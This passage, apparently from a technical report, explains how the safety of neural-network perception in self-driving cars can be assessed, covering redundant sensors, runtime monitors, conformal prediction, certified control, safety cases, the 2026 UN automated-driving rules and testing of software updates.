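The Wuppertal researchers measured this correlation for pairs of networks that recognised handwritten letters or small photographs, and it ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Using a different network design or method of setting the starting weights made almost no difference. Separate training images helped most, lowering the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58. They then penalised networks during training for making the same mistakes. A mild penalty made the pair slightly more accurate together, but the penalties that pushed the correlation below 0.3 also cut the networks' average accuracy from 91 to about 72 percent. To imitate different sensors, they showed each of five networks the same three-dimensional digit from a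 different angle, which gave a correlation of about 0.25. They concluded that redundancy could reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

Cameras and radar differ much more than two views of a digit. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that radar is largely unaffected by poor light and works well in bad weather. The correlation in a real car could therefore be well below 0.25, but the company would have to show this. Under the $3/n$ formula, the company needs 60 of one channel's misses, all of objects that the other channel detected, to show that fewer than 5 percent of that channel's misses are shared. A channel that misses one pedestrian in 25,000 takes 1.5 million encounters to produce 60 misses, as many as the direct test would have taken. Gottschalk and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different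 calculation.

A second channel can still make the car much safer, since missing 51 objects in a million is about 20 times better than missing 1,000. But a certifier can't multiply the two channels' miss rates together and accept the result.

Some designs combine all the sensor data in a single network, which leaves no separate channels to test. Possenti and colleagues note that combining sensors can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it, so the car may keep driving with less redundancy than its makers assume. They provide 94 routines for adding faults to camera, lidar and radar recordings. An assessor could use these to degrade two sensors at once and count the joint misses.

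A car that brakes whenever any channel reports an obstacle also brakes for every channel's false alarms. Requiring two of three channels to agree avoids most of these. If each channel independently misses one object in a thousand, two or more channels would miss the same object about three times in a million.

### Software that watches the network

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the network's confidence is low. This works badly for missed pedestrians, because a detector that overlooks someone often produces no box and therefore no score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested the idea with a lidar detector on nuScenes. In 15 percent of the frames, the detector missed at least one road user in a strip reaching 50 metres ahead of the car. Confidence scores predicted these frames worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tended to contain more objects and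 so had a higher top score.

Their own monitor instead uses statistics of the detector's internal activity over the last second and a half. It does better than guessing but raises many false alarms. To catch half the frames with a miss, it also flags 24 percent of the frames without one. To catch 80 percent it flags 50 percent, and to catch 95 percent it flags 76 percent, so the alarm would sound in nearly four out of five frames overall.

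Many of the misses may not have mattered. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) rated perception errors by how hard the car would have to brake or swerve, or how much speed it would lose to a phantom object. Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose. A monitor that looked only for dangerous misses might raise fewer alarms.

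Other monitors look for objects unlike anything in the training data. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) models which image features are typical of roads, cars, people and other known classes, then flags regions whose features are unlikely for any of them. When set to catch 95 percent of the pixels in unfamiliar objects, the method wrongly flags 0.04 percent of ordinary pixels on a benchmark of small obstacles on the road. It wrongly flags 4.1 percent on a benchmark of larger objects anywhere in the scene, and 23.4 percent on a third benchmark, called PANIC. It also takes 7.7 seconds per image, during which a car at 45 miles per hour travels about 155 metres. This is too slow for triggering the brakes, but the method can be used to search recordings for new training examples.

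Detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't solve the problem of people missed in ordinary scenes. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) used monitors to reject photographs in which a detector had probably missed someone. The detector found 64.3 percent of the people in all the photographs. It found 65.1 to 65.5 percent in the photographs accepted by three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs. A monitor trained on the detector's misses raised the figure to 84.5 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In photographs of rain, snow and fog, this monitor raised the figure only from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. These were everyday photographs rather than driving data.

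That monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision network and treats a mismatch as a warning. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a similar comparison on a Volkswagen test car, where disagreement between two different perception models can trigger a safe response. Neither comparison helps if both networks make the same mistake, so shared causes of error limit monitors as well as redundant channels.

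Monitors can also miss confident mistakes. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a perception network failed its safety requirement in 31 of 100 difficult runs without any internal sign of trouble. A monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the network had confidently mislabelled a pedestrian, for example as a statue. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but by the $3/n$ formula its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 33.

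### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. Suppose a company wants the set to contain the true answer 99 percent of the time. It takes 999 labelled encounters that it did not use in training and scores each as one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It then finds the 990th smallest score, say 0.93. On the road, the software keeps every label with a score of at most 0.93, or a probability of at least 0.07. If the network gives "vehicle" 0.60, "bicycle" 0.25, "pedestrian" 0.12 and "other" 0.03, the set contains the first three.

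If the new encounter comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99 percent chance of being among the lowest 990. This guarantee holds even for a poor network, although the sets will then be large.

The planner can use the set by choosing an action that is safe for every possibility in it. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) did this for a system that steers aircraft along taxiways. That system reached unsafe states less often than one whose safety rules relied on a single estimate. Sometimes no such action exists, and the system then has to abort or hand over to a person.

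The 99 percent is an average over encounters, so if one encounter in 20 happens at night, the set could be right 99.5 percent of the time by day and 89.5 percent at night. Calibrating separately for night driving would fix this. Guaranteeing a failure rate of two per million takes at least 499,999 calibration encounters. With fewer, the set has to include every label. The guarantee applies only to labels, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian the detector never boxed.

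Most importantly, future encounters have to resemble the calibration data. If the company calibrates in dry weather and the car drives into sleet, a new score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) studies this problem in systems that steer directly from images, including small racing cars. Its software predicts the chance that the car will remain safe over the next several frames. When conditions changed, adapting the predictor to the new, unlabelled images helped keep it accurate. But this adaptation changes the predictor's weights during use, whereas the certifier tested it with fixed weights.

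### Checking each action

A separate checker that can veto dangerous actions should ideally be simple enough to verify, but a simple checker has trouble interpreting sensor data. Lidar pulses bounce off snowflakes, so a checker that brakes whenever a few lidar points are close will stop the car on an empty road when it snows. If it waits for many close points instead, it may let the car hit a motorcycle. Filtering out the snow properly takes complicated code, which is hard to verify.

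*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by requiring the main driving software to supply the evidence. That software can use any method, including neural networks, to filter out the snow. It then submits a certificate containing its proposed action and a selection of lidar points, which the sensor has digitally signed so that the software can't alter them. The checker confirms that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points span the whole lane and that the gaps between neighbouring points are small. Each point shows that a laser pulse travelled that far without hitting anything, so an object both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can't be within the stopping distance. If the main software wrongly discards the points reflected by a real obstacle, it leaves a gap that is too large, and the checker rejects the certificate.

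The checker for this task has 32 lines of code, and the researchers proved it correct by hand. The software that produces the certificates has 2,162 lines, including libraries. In tests, the checker let a one-tenth-scale car continue through confetti representing snow. After the researchers made the main software ignore plastic cables representing fallen branches, the checker stopped the car for them.

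This removes the neural network from the part of the system that has to be correct, but leaves the lidar in it. The checker can't tell a paper bag from a falling rock, and a tall, thin pole can fit between the lidar points. The checker also tests only whether the lane is empty now, so it would allow the car to approach a child about to step off the kerb. A bug in the main software can stop the car on a clear road. An end-to-end network would need extra software to produce certificates, because it doesn't normally output evidence for its actions.

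Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, checks actions against explicit driving rules. If all road users obeyed them, there would be no crashes. One rule requires a car to keep enough distance to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. Ignoring any acceleration before the car reacts, the minimum gap is

$$d = v_r t + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

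where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, $t$ is the rear car's reaction time, and $b_r$ and $b_f$ are their braking rates. If both drive at 20 metres per second, the rear car reacts in one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the front one brakes at 8, the gap must be at least 28 metres.

Reviewers can check the RSS braking rule as easily as they can check a brake controller, but the rule relies on speeds and distances from the perception system. Miao and colleagues tested cruise controllers that included the rule in 54 simulated scenarios. All 54 ended safely when the simulator supplied the true positions. With learned perception, the nine clear-weather scenarios still ended safely, but in all 45 scenarios with bad weather or darkness, the car either hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

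RSS makes perception errors easier to judge, much as a perception contract does. In the example above, overestimating a 60-metre gap by two metres does no harm, but overestimating a 27-metre gap by the same amount hides a violation. A company can add a margin for measurement errors of this size, but no margin helps if the perception system doesn't detect the vehicle at all.

### Restricting where and when the car drives

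Miao and colleagues' system would have avoided every failure in the experiment if it had driven only in clear weather. Nine simulated scenarios are very weak evidence that it would be safe in clear weather generally, and the researchers deliberately chose extreme conditions for the others. Still, restricting the operational design domain is the most direct way to reduce the range of conditions the data must cover.

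Operating restrictions remove whole combinations of conditions from the checklist. A company whose cars never drive in heavy rain no longer needs the 3 million encounters it would take to record 300 wheelchair users in that weather. Restrictions can also lower the average miss rate without changing the network's weights. The example network missed 11 pedestrians per million on rainy nights and 1 per million otherwise, and excluding rainy nights would halve its average.

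Lower speeds make crashes less severe and detection easier. On a wet road, slowing from 45 to 30 miles per hour roughly halves the stopping distance. The car can then stop in time even if the network first detects a pedestrian at about half the distance, where she appears twice as tall in the image and covers four times as many pixels.

A restriction doesn't help with rare cases that also occur inside the permitted conditions, such as a person in a carnival costume crossing the road on a dry afternoon. It also doesn't help if the car fails to notice that conditions have changed.

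Some limits are easy to enforce. Ordinary software can compare the car's position with a map and its speed with a maximum, and ISO 26262 suits such software well. A company can also change the limits for its whole fleet, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways. Limits on weather are harder to enforce, since fog can make the perception system report fewer objects, just as it would on an empty road. The car can check whether it still detects objects known to be there, such as a mapped road sign 100 metres ahead. Weather also usually changes over minutes, so the software can combine thousands of frames with forecasts and reports from other cars. It has much less time to recognise a police officer directing traffic around a crash.

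### Remote assistance and safe stopping

A car with no driver has to respond safely when it detects a problem it can't handle. Zimmermann and colleagues mention that it could ask a human operator or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing down and pulling over.

In remote assistance, a person in a control centre looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a route, while the car typically keeps control of its steering and brakes. This can help a stationary car get around a blocked lane, but if a pedestrian steps out three seconds ahead of a moving car, the operator has too little time to understand the scene and respond. Remote assistance also depends on the car sending a request, which it won't do if neither the network nor the monitor has detected a problem.

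The number of requests for help matters too. In early 2026, Waymo's fleet drove about 550,000 miles a day. If each car requested help once every 100 miles and each request took two minutes, an average of about eight operators would be busy at any time. At one request per mile, the average would be more than 750. A power cut that disabled traffic lights across a city could make hundreds of cars request help at once, so a certifier should check what the cars do while they wait.

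Stopping carries its own risks, as when a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car also has to use whatever sensors still work to find a place to stop. If glare has blinded the camera, the car needs another way to find the hard shoulder. The certifier therefore needs tests of the stopping manoeuvre under the faults that are supposed to trigger it.

Unnecessary stops can cancel much of the safety that a monitor adds. Suppose one unplanned stop in 100,000 leads to a serious crash. A monitor that caused one unnecessary stop every 1,000 miles would then cause one serious crash per 100 million miles, as many as the example company tolerates from missed pedestrians. The false-alarm rates that Yatbaz and colleagues measured are too high for a car to stop at every alarm. A company can instead have the car slow down for weak warnings, which shortens its stopping distance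 in case the network has missed someone.

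## Building the safety case and seeking approval

A company seeking approval connects all its evidence in a safety case, because no single coverage count, test result or backup system shows that a car is acceptably safe. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as evidence plus a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

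### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from one broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe when it drives itself in this city in any weather except snow". Its writers split it into smaller claims until they can support each with evidence, and explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree, using a standard notation with separate symbols for claims, assumptions, context and evidence.

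Suppose one of the smaller claims is that the detector misses at most two pedestrians per million encounters, and the evidence is a test of 1.5 million encounters without a miss. The claim also depends on the encounters being a random sample, the reference labels including every pedestrian present, and the car running the same weights that the company tested. If any of these assumptions is false, the test result no longer supports the claim. Reviewers can check the assumptions one at a time, which is much harder with an unorganized set of test reports.

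The safety case has to give an accountable person good enough reasons to accept the remaining risk. A critic therefore has to show that those reasons are weak, and pointing out that the tests were incomplete is not enough.

### Six stages for a pedestrian detector

Paterson and colleagues, at the University of York, developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Engineers work through its six stages while they develop the network, and go back to earlier stages when they find problems. For the example company's pedestrian detector, the case might look like this:

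| AMLAS stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The case covers the hazards this detector can cause in this car and city | Hazard analysis, operational design domain |
| 2. Requirements | Two misses per million encounters keeps the car within its crash limit | Crash budget, simulated misses |
| 3. Data | The training data cover the operating conditions, and the test data are a random sample | Coverage counts, label checks, sampling records |
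| 4. Training | The procedure produces suitable networks | Results from repeated training runs |
| 5. Verification | The chosen network meets the requirement | 1.5 million new encounters without a miss |
| 6. Deployment | The detector still meets the requirement when installed in the car | Tests on the car's own computer and sensors |

Stage 2 is easy to get wrong. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI, works through it for a stop-sign detector. Hawkins first divides the number of signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles by the number it will pass in that distance, which gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. The derivation then accounts for how many camera frames the car's decision software needs and how far away the car must start braking. The resulting requirements include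 finding stop signs on the car's path in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres and placing them within 1.2 metres of their true position.

If a detector must recognise signs in, say, 95 percent of frames, it could meet that requirement and still fail to recognise one sign in 20 in any frame, because the requirement counts frames rather than signs. The safety case therefore needs a requirement for each sign or pedestrian as well as for each frame.

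Whether 80 metres is enough also depends on speed. By the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues use, a car on wet asphalt can stop within that distance only at speeds up to about 39 miles per hour. If the car may drive faster than that in the rain, the evidence for this requirement doesn't support the claim that it can stop in time.

### Where missing data and chance enter the argument

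Paterson and colleagues accept that nobody can supply a complete set of inputs for a camera-based detector. In a safety case, the company therefore has to estimate how incomplete its set is. In the earlier Good–Turing example, the chance that the next encounter was of a new type was 0.00012, and the network failed on one new type in ten. If these were all pedestrian encounters, that would mean 12 misses per million, six times the limit. To meet the limit, the network could fail on no more than one new type in 60, even if it never missed a pedestrian of a familiar type. A company that wrote only "the training data are representative" might not have noticed the problem.

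ISO/PAS 8800 also has a procedure for gaps that developers know about, though it doesn't help with weaknesses nobody has found. As Hawkins describes it, developers have to tell the vehicle's designers if the AI system meets its requirements in only part of its input space. If the detector misses too many people on rainy nights, the designers can exclude rainy nights, lower the car's speed or add another sensor. The top claim is then narrower, but the evidence supports it.

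Run-to-run variation weakens the fourth-stage claim about the training procedure, but not the fifth-stage claim about one frozen network that passed a test on fresh data. The company should therefore base its safety case mainly on the fifth-stage claim, identify the tested weights exactly, and state how many networks it trained.

ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to evaluate how differences between their development computers and the car's computer, including differences in rounding, could affect safety.

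### What each standard adds

Under ISO 21448, engineers try to reduce hazards that arise without a fault, in both known and unknown scenarios. They also have to justify how much risk may remain. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several principles for this, including that the new system should be at least as safe overall as the existing one and that developers should reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

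These principles can lead to different verdicts. A car that halved road deaths would pass the first, but it would probably fail the second if a cheap extra sensor could have prevented many of the remaining deaths. A safety case should therefore state which principle it uses before presenting a crash rate.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the learned component itself. Besides its rules on data, it requires developers to justify their choice of AI method, trace each AI safety requirement to a vehicle requirement or a known weakness, and build an assurance argument from the results.

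UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and the people who operate it. It lists topics and common mistakes that the case has to address, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark or minimum test mileage. The list is useful for finding omissions, but a company could address every topic and still have poor evidence for some of them. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a similarly broad ISO document, ISO/TS 5083, which extends the principles of ISO 26262 to cars that can't rely on a driver to take over.

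### Components rated as not safety-critical

Engineers using ISO 26262 grade each hazard from A to D, with D the strictest, based on its severity, exposure and controllability. If the combined risk is low enough, they rate the hazard QM, for "quality management", and ordinary quality controls are sufficient. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that companies wrongly treat QM components as irrelevant to safety.

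Their example is a driver-assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A learned component checks the lane markings and the shape of the road. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. The engineers rated this hazard QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible for the car. But their separate ISO 21448 analysis found that the mistake could cause severe injuries, so they had to assess the remaining risk. For the example, they assumed that this risk was too high and required different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car was within its permitted conditions.

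This argument is convincing, especially for rare situations. In the ISO 26262 grading table, a hazard that could cause severe but probably survivable injuries, and that most drivers could control, is rated QM in the two lowest of the four exposure classes and A or B in the two highest. Training data also most often lack rare situations, so the rating can exempt a component from close analysis where it is most likely to fail.

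The problem is smaller for a robotaxi because nobody in the car can correct a mistake. A hazard that is likely to be fatal is therefore rated at least ASIL A, however rare the situation. A less severe hazard can still be rated QM if the situation is rare enough.

### Waymo's release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, describes how a company can decide whether a new software release is ready. It treats the decision as an assessment of the risk that would remain after deployment, and proposes criteria that other companies could apply to different technology. An earlier Waymo paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the car's hardware and software design, behavioural hazards from how it drives, and operational hazards, such as a car stranded with passengers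 inside, from running the service.

Using several criteria makes it harder to overlook a specific weakness when the average is good. A release could have a low predicted crash rate overall but react late to cyclists, and a separate collision-avoidance test could reveal this. The criteria also give engineers a reason to hold back a release before anyone is hurt.

The 2025 paper describes a method but does not give the numerical thresholds for Waymo's releases. An outsider can therefore judge whether the process is sensible, but not whether a particular release passed or by how much. For that, a certifier would need the thresholds, the results and a record of any exceptions that managers approved.

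### Criticisms of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Britain's Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case, but in 2006 one of the planes caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the case had already assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the dangers behind the accident.

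Leveson proposes searching instead for ways the system could cause harm. Her hazard analysis method, as Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, models the sensors, controllers, people and surroundings to identify unsafe control actions. A safety case can include such an analysis, along with every objection its writers have considered and the evidence that answered it. The company can also pay a separate team to find new objections. These steps reduce the bias but don't remove it, because the company still decides whether an objection has been answered.

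It's also hard to express confidence in a whole case as a number. Suppose the top claim requires ten smaller claims to be true, and assessors are 95 percent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. If all the doubts have the same cause, the chance is 95 percent. In the worst case, where no two claims are false together, it is 50 percent. Assessors usually don't know how the doubts are related, so a precise overall figure would be misleading.

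A company can still quantify the parts that rest on statistics, such as the miss rate, and assume the worst case when it combines them. For the rest, an assessor can ask which claim would weaken the safety case most if it were false. For the detector, this is probably the claim that the test encounters were a random sample, because a biased sample would undermine the evidence from all 1.5 million encounters.

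A more practical problem is access, because the company writes the safety case, chooses the evidence and holds the data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and self-driving developers in the United States, objected to parts of a draft UN safety regulation. It argued that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess self-driving systems in complex situations, and that third-party review doesn't make judgements about a company's processes any less subjective. It also warned about exposing confidential business information.

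The objection about capacity is reasonable, but it is also a reason to give assessors better evidence. They can test the most important claim without a copy of the weights. An assessor could choose recordings at random from the fleet, have independent people label them, and watch the company run the frozen network on them. This would keep the company's software secret, and the assessor would no longer depend on a test set the company selected.

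### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules on automated driving, with largely the same technical requirements. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. A safety management system is the set of procedures and responsibilities a company uses to find and control risks. Test environments, including simulators, must also meet strict credibility criteria.

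The rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page that tracks the negotiations. Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and tests on real roads. Late amendments in June also required them to document the limits of each simulation toolchain and how the car responds to failures, for instance by using redundant systems or switching off a function, according to the same page.

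The car must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash comparison, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft set no baseline for a competent and careful driver and gave no way to show that a car matches one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts have since proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept and could compare the car with crash data or a model of good driving. Two companies could therefore choose different benchmarks, so an approval authority needs to examine the choice of benchmark as closely as the result.

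The Alliance also objected to the draft's requirement that the car's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". No network with a miss rate above zero can guarantee that. The Alliance wanted the rule to be based on unreasonable risk instead, which would fit better with a safety case built on a crash budget.

The rules are meant to be technology-neutral, so a manufacturer has to make a safety case whether engineers wrote the software or a network learned it. Separate work on learned systems continues. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the experts consider specific requirements for end-to-end networks, because their decisions are hard to trace and accidents are hard to investigate. The Netherlands proposed an AI management system covering data, model development and changes to the model, instead of AI tests for each product. GlobalAutoRegs lists both proposals.

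Britain has pointed out that some requirements in one of the two sets of rules lack instructions for assessing them. The experts may fix such problems in further amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### When the rules take effect

News reports gave different dates partly because the two sets of rules have different legal routes:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
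|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| How it works | Countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals | Each country decides how to put it into national law |
| Status in early December 2026 | Awaiting the end of the objection period | Established on 24 June 2026 |

The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, it counts as adopted after six months and enters into force the same day. That would be at the end of January 2027, which matches the date a UN official gave the news agency AFP, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave a date about one month after adoption, which doesn't fit the formal notice.

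The Global Technical Regulation has no single date on which cars everywhere must comply. Twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain, voted for it, and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is then expected to begin incorporating some or all of the text into its own rules. A country that can't must explain why in writing.

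### National rules

The United States voted for the global regulation, but manufacturers there still certify their own cars and, for now, don't need federal approval of a safety case. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective and measurable, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a car complies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that a safety case doesn't fit this model, because it concerns the company's internal processes as well as the car's performance. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until the end of July 2027.

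The EU requires approval before a manufacturer can put a vehicle on the market. Under its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept and validation results, including those from simulators. Manufacturers must also have a safety management system and report data from cars in use. The regulation originally covered only vehicles made in small series.

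Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the government to authorise self-driving vehicles and to hold a named company responsible for how each one drives. The safety principles under the act must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, much as the UN rules do. The government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027 and to allow some pilot services earlier.

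China told the UN working group in January 2026 that its national regulation was based on the draft global text but had additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Robotaxi companies there also need local permission, which can limit the area and the number of cars, as in Guangzhou. These limits suit learned perception well because the authority can compare the company's evidence with the streets where the cars will drive, and wait for more evidence before allowing a larger fleet.

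## Retraining, software updates and failures after release

The evidence behind an approval describes the release the company tested, and the company will usually replace that release within months. It may do so to correct a fault, add a city or train the network on rare cases its fleet has recorded. An update meant to help the network recognise wheelchair users at night can also change how it handles cyclists at noon. The new network therefore needs its own evidence, even if its average score has gone up.

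### New mistakes in a better network

A negative flip is an input that the old network handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) counted negative flips in networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Replacing a small network with a larger one cut the error rate from 30.24 to 25.85 percent. For every 10,000 photographs, the larger network corrected 928 of the smaller one's mistakes but made 489 new ones, a net gain of 439.

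They repeated the comparison for other kinds of update, with and without focal distillation, a training method that keeps the new network close to the old one:

| What changed | Error, old to new (%) | Negative flips (%) | New error with focal distillation (%) | Negative flips with focal distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except chance in training | 30.24 to 30.29 | 6.44 | 30.63 | 2.50 |
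| Larger network | 30.24 to 25.85 | 4.89 | 26.32 | 2.90 |
| Larger network of another design | 30.24 to 22.86 | 4.03 | 23.52 | 2.50 |
| Twice as many training images | 28.58 to 23.65 | 3.98 | 25.20 | 2.89 |
| Twice as many categories | 19.30 to 23.65 | 8.05 | 24.14 | 7.07 |

The last row shows a risk for a carmaker that wants its detector to recognise a new type of road user. Yan and colleagues tested both networks only on photographs from the original 500 categories, and adding 500 more categories made the network worse at recognising the original ones. Starting the new training run from the old network's weights did not prevent negative flips.

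These percentages are much too high for a pedestrian detector that meets a strict limit, because every negative flip is also an error by the new network. A detector that misses two pedestrians per million encounters can have at most two negative flips per million. Testing the new detector on enough fresh encounters therefore also establishes an upper limit on its rate of negative flips. Negative flips matter most when the company wants to skip that test and rely on the old results, or when the new misses all affect one group, such as wheelchair users.

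### Keeping the old network's correct answers

Focal distillation adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For image $i$, the total is

$$\ell_i + (1 + 5c_i)\,D_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the usual loss, $D_i$ measures how far the new network's output is from the old one's, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old network got the image right and 0 if it didn't. The new network therefore pays six times as much for departing from a correct answer as for departing from a wrong one. Yan and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to images that the old network got right, but this prevented far fewer flips. They concluded that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images to reproduce its correct answers.

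With the larger network, the method prevented 199 new mistakes per 10,000 photographs but left 246 old ones uncorrected, so total errors rose by 47. This drawback was greatest when the new network had twice as many training images, probably because imitating the old network kept it from learning all it could from the extra images. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, describe the same trade-off between matching old predictions and learning from new data.

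A new miss is no more dangerous to a pedestrian than one the old model also made. A company therefore shouldn't accept a higher total miss rate just to have fewer negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong), although fewer flips make it easier to argue that old evidence still applies.

Averaging 16 networks in both the old and the new version reduced flips to 1.64 percent without this loss of accuracy, but it needs 16 times as much computing. Adam and colleagues propose keeping only the old and new networks, and using the new network's answer only when it is more confident than the old one. They proved that the combination is at least as accurate as the new network alone if both networks' confidence matches how often they are right. The method would help little with missed pedestrians, who often get no confidence score.

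### Road miles for a short-lived release

Waymo's fleet adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would take more than 16 months to drive the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. Waymo replaces its software sooner than that. It deployed its release of 20 August 2025 broadly in mid-September and had replaced it in every car by 17 November, according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

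At today's pace, Waymo's cars would drive about 35 million miles in nine weeks. If nobody died in that distance, Waymo could be 95 percent confident only that the release's death rate was below about eight times the human average. Injury crashes are more common, so they provide more evidence. Human drivers would have about 130 of them in 35 million miles on the same streets, and Waymo's cars, at their average rate, about 24. Waymo can therefore show that a release greatly reduces injuries before the next one replaces it, but not that it reduces deaths.

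A new fault may not show up in crash or injury counts. For example, cars running the August release drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone.

### When old miles count for a new release

Miles driven by earlier releases count as evidence for a new one to the extent that the company can show the new release is no worse. Zhao and colleagues' calculation for a second city also applies to a second release, so the surer the assessor is that the second release is no worse than the first, the fewer new miles the car needs to drive.

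Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, have analysed how much confidence a company can gain by starting with limited operation and expanding as safe miles accumulate. A simplified version of the reasoning considers one possible fault, such as driving past stopped school buses. Let $\theta$ be the probability that the release doesn't have the fault. If it does, the car fails in an unknown share $q$ of its encounters with buses. After $n$ encounters without a failure, the chance of getting through $m$ more is

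$$\frac{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^{n+m}}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^{n}}$$

A cautious assessor uses the value of $q$ that makes this chance smallest. That value is intermediate, because a frequent failure would already have happened and a very rare one probably won't happen soon. If $\theta$ is 90 percent and the car has handled 1,000 encounters with buses correctly, the chance that it handles the next 100 correctly is at least 99.6 percent, and for the next 1,000 it is at least 97.4 percent. It is therefore much easier to justify a small number of further encounters than a large one.

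Now the company updates the software, and its engineers are 95 percent sure that the update has not made the car behave worse around buses. If that judgement is independent of the earlier evidence, the guaranteed chance of handling the next 1,000 encounters correctly falls from 97.4 to 92.5 percent. The doubt about the update is larger than the doubt left over from the road record, and driving more miles with the old release would barely help.

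Engineers have better grounds for such confidence if most of the software is unchanged, the cars keep driving in the same conditions, and both versions respond the same way to a large set of recorded encounters. It is not enough that a change looks limited. The rule that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses was in the software before August 2025, but it caused trouble only after engineers changed a different function, which predicts what other road users intend to do.

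### Testing and releasing an update

Before an update reaches cars, the company can run regression tests on recordings of everything that earlier versions got wrong, along with a large sample of ordinary encounters. These tests suit a detector especially well because its output can't change what the camera has already recorded. A data centre can repeat 1.5 million encounters without putting a car on the road. The company should report negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, separately for each operating condition, because the total can be small even if the detector has become much worse at night.

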